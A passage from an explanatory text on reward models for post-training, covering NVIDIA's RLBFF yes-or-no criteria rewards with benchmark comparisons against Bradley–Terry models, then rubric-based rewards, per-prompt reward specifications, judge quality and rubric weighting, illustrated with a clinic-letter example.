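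A developer can also divide the judgment of each answer into separate criteria, rather than sorting whole requests. In the NVIDIA paper *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) turned human feedback into yes-or-no questions. They hoped to combine the breadth of human feedback with the clarity of a verifiable reward.

The researchers started with about 40,000 examples, each with two responses and up to three written comments on each response. DeepSeek-V3 extracted the criteria behind each comment and had to quote the words that supported them. For example, a comment that some corrected code could use more inline comments became "includes inline comments: no". The researchers dropped criteria that a response met only partially, then kept only those on which the annotators' comments overlapped. This reduced 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their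 majority verdict agreed with the extracted criteria in 88.9% of cases.

The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one criterion, and predicts "yes" or "no". Its score is

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A score of 0 means that the model assigns the two equal probability, so scores have a natural zero, unlike those of a Bradley–Terry model.

The table compares the method with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. PrincipleBench is a set of 487 response pairs that the researchers built to test criteria such as clarity, relevance and lack of repetition. All figures are percentages.

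| Reward model | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | RM-Bench, overall | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry | 89.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, scalar | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes-or-no criteria, with reasoning | 88.9 | 83.4 | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Naming the criterion greatly reduced the influence of style, shrinking the gap between the easy and hard comparisons from 25 points to 5. However, the researchers chose the criterion that best suited each category of test. When they used "accuracy of information" throughout, the scalar model's JudgeBench score fell to 70.9%, only 2 points above the Bradley–Terry model. A developer who uses such a model therefore still has the routing problem of picking the right criterion for each request.

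Reasoning raised scores on the two benchmarks that mostly test correctness but lowered the score on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models focus on correctness and give too little weight to qualities such as clarity. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning version also scored lower on PrincipleBench's accuracy criterion (84.0%, versus 89.4% without reasoning).

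The researchers also used the reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B. Its score on Arena-Hard v2, in which a language model compares answers to difficult requests, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it to only 47.5%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the criteria, since the Bradley–Terry model couldn't reason before scoring.

### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric lists several criteria for judging one answer. A language model judges each criterion separately, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward. For the clinic letter, the criteria might be that the answer places 6.1% in the prediabetes range, avoids unexplained medical terms, and sounds reassuring without being misleading. Correctness and preference then have separate criteria, so nobody has to decide whether the request calls for a correctness check or a preference judgment.

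*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that prepares a rubric for each prompt, along with a set of small programs that test any hard constraints. During training, the system merges each answer's rubric score, program score and overall quality score into one reward. It prepares the rubric and programs only once per prompt, so they add little overhead when the policy answers the same prompt many times.

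*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubric rewards depend strongly on the quality of the model that applies the rubric. They also depend on who writes it. When Kawabata and Sugawara gave their small judges rubrics written by models of the same size, average accuracy fell by about 2 points for the Tulu 3 judge and rose by only about 1 point for the Qwen3-8B judge. If a model gets the prediabetes range wrong, it may write a rubric that rewards the wrong explanation, and every answer to that prompt would then be graded with the same faulty rubric.

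Rubrics also need weights, as RM-R1's criteria do. If one line of the clinic rubric concerns the test result and three concern clarity and tone, the warm but wrong explanation could win by three points to one. To prevent this, the developer can count the other lines only if the answer meets the factual one.
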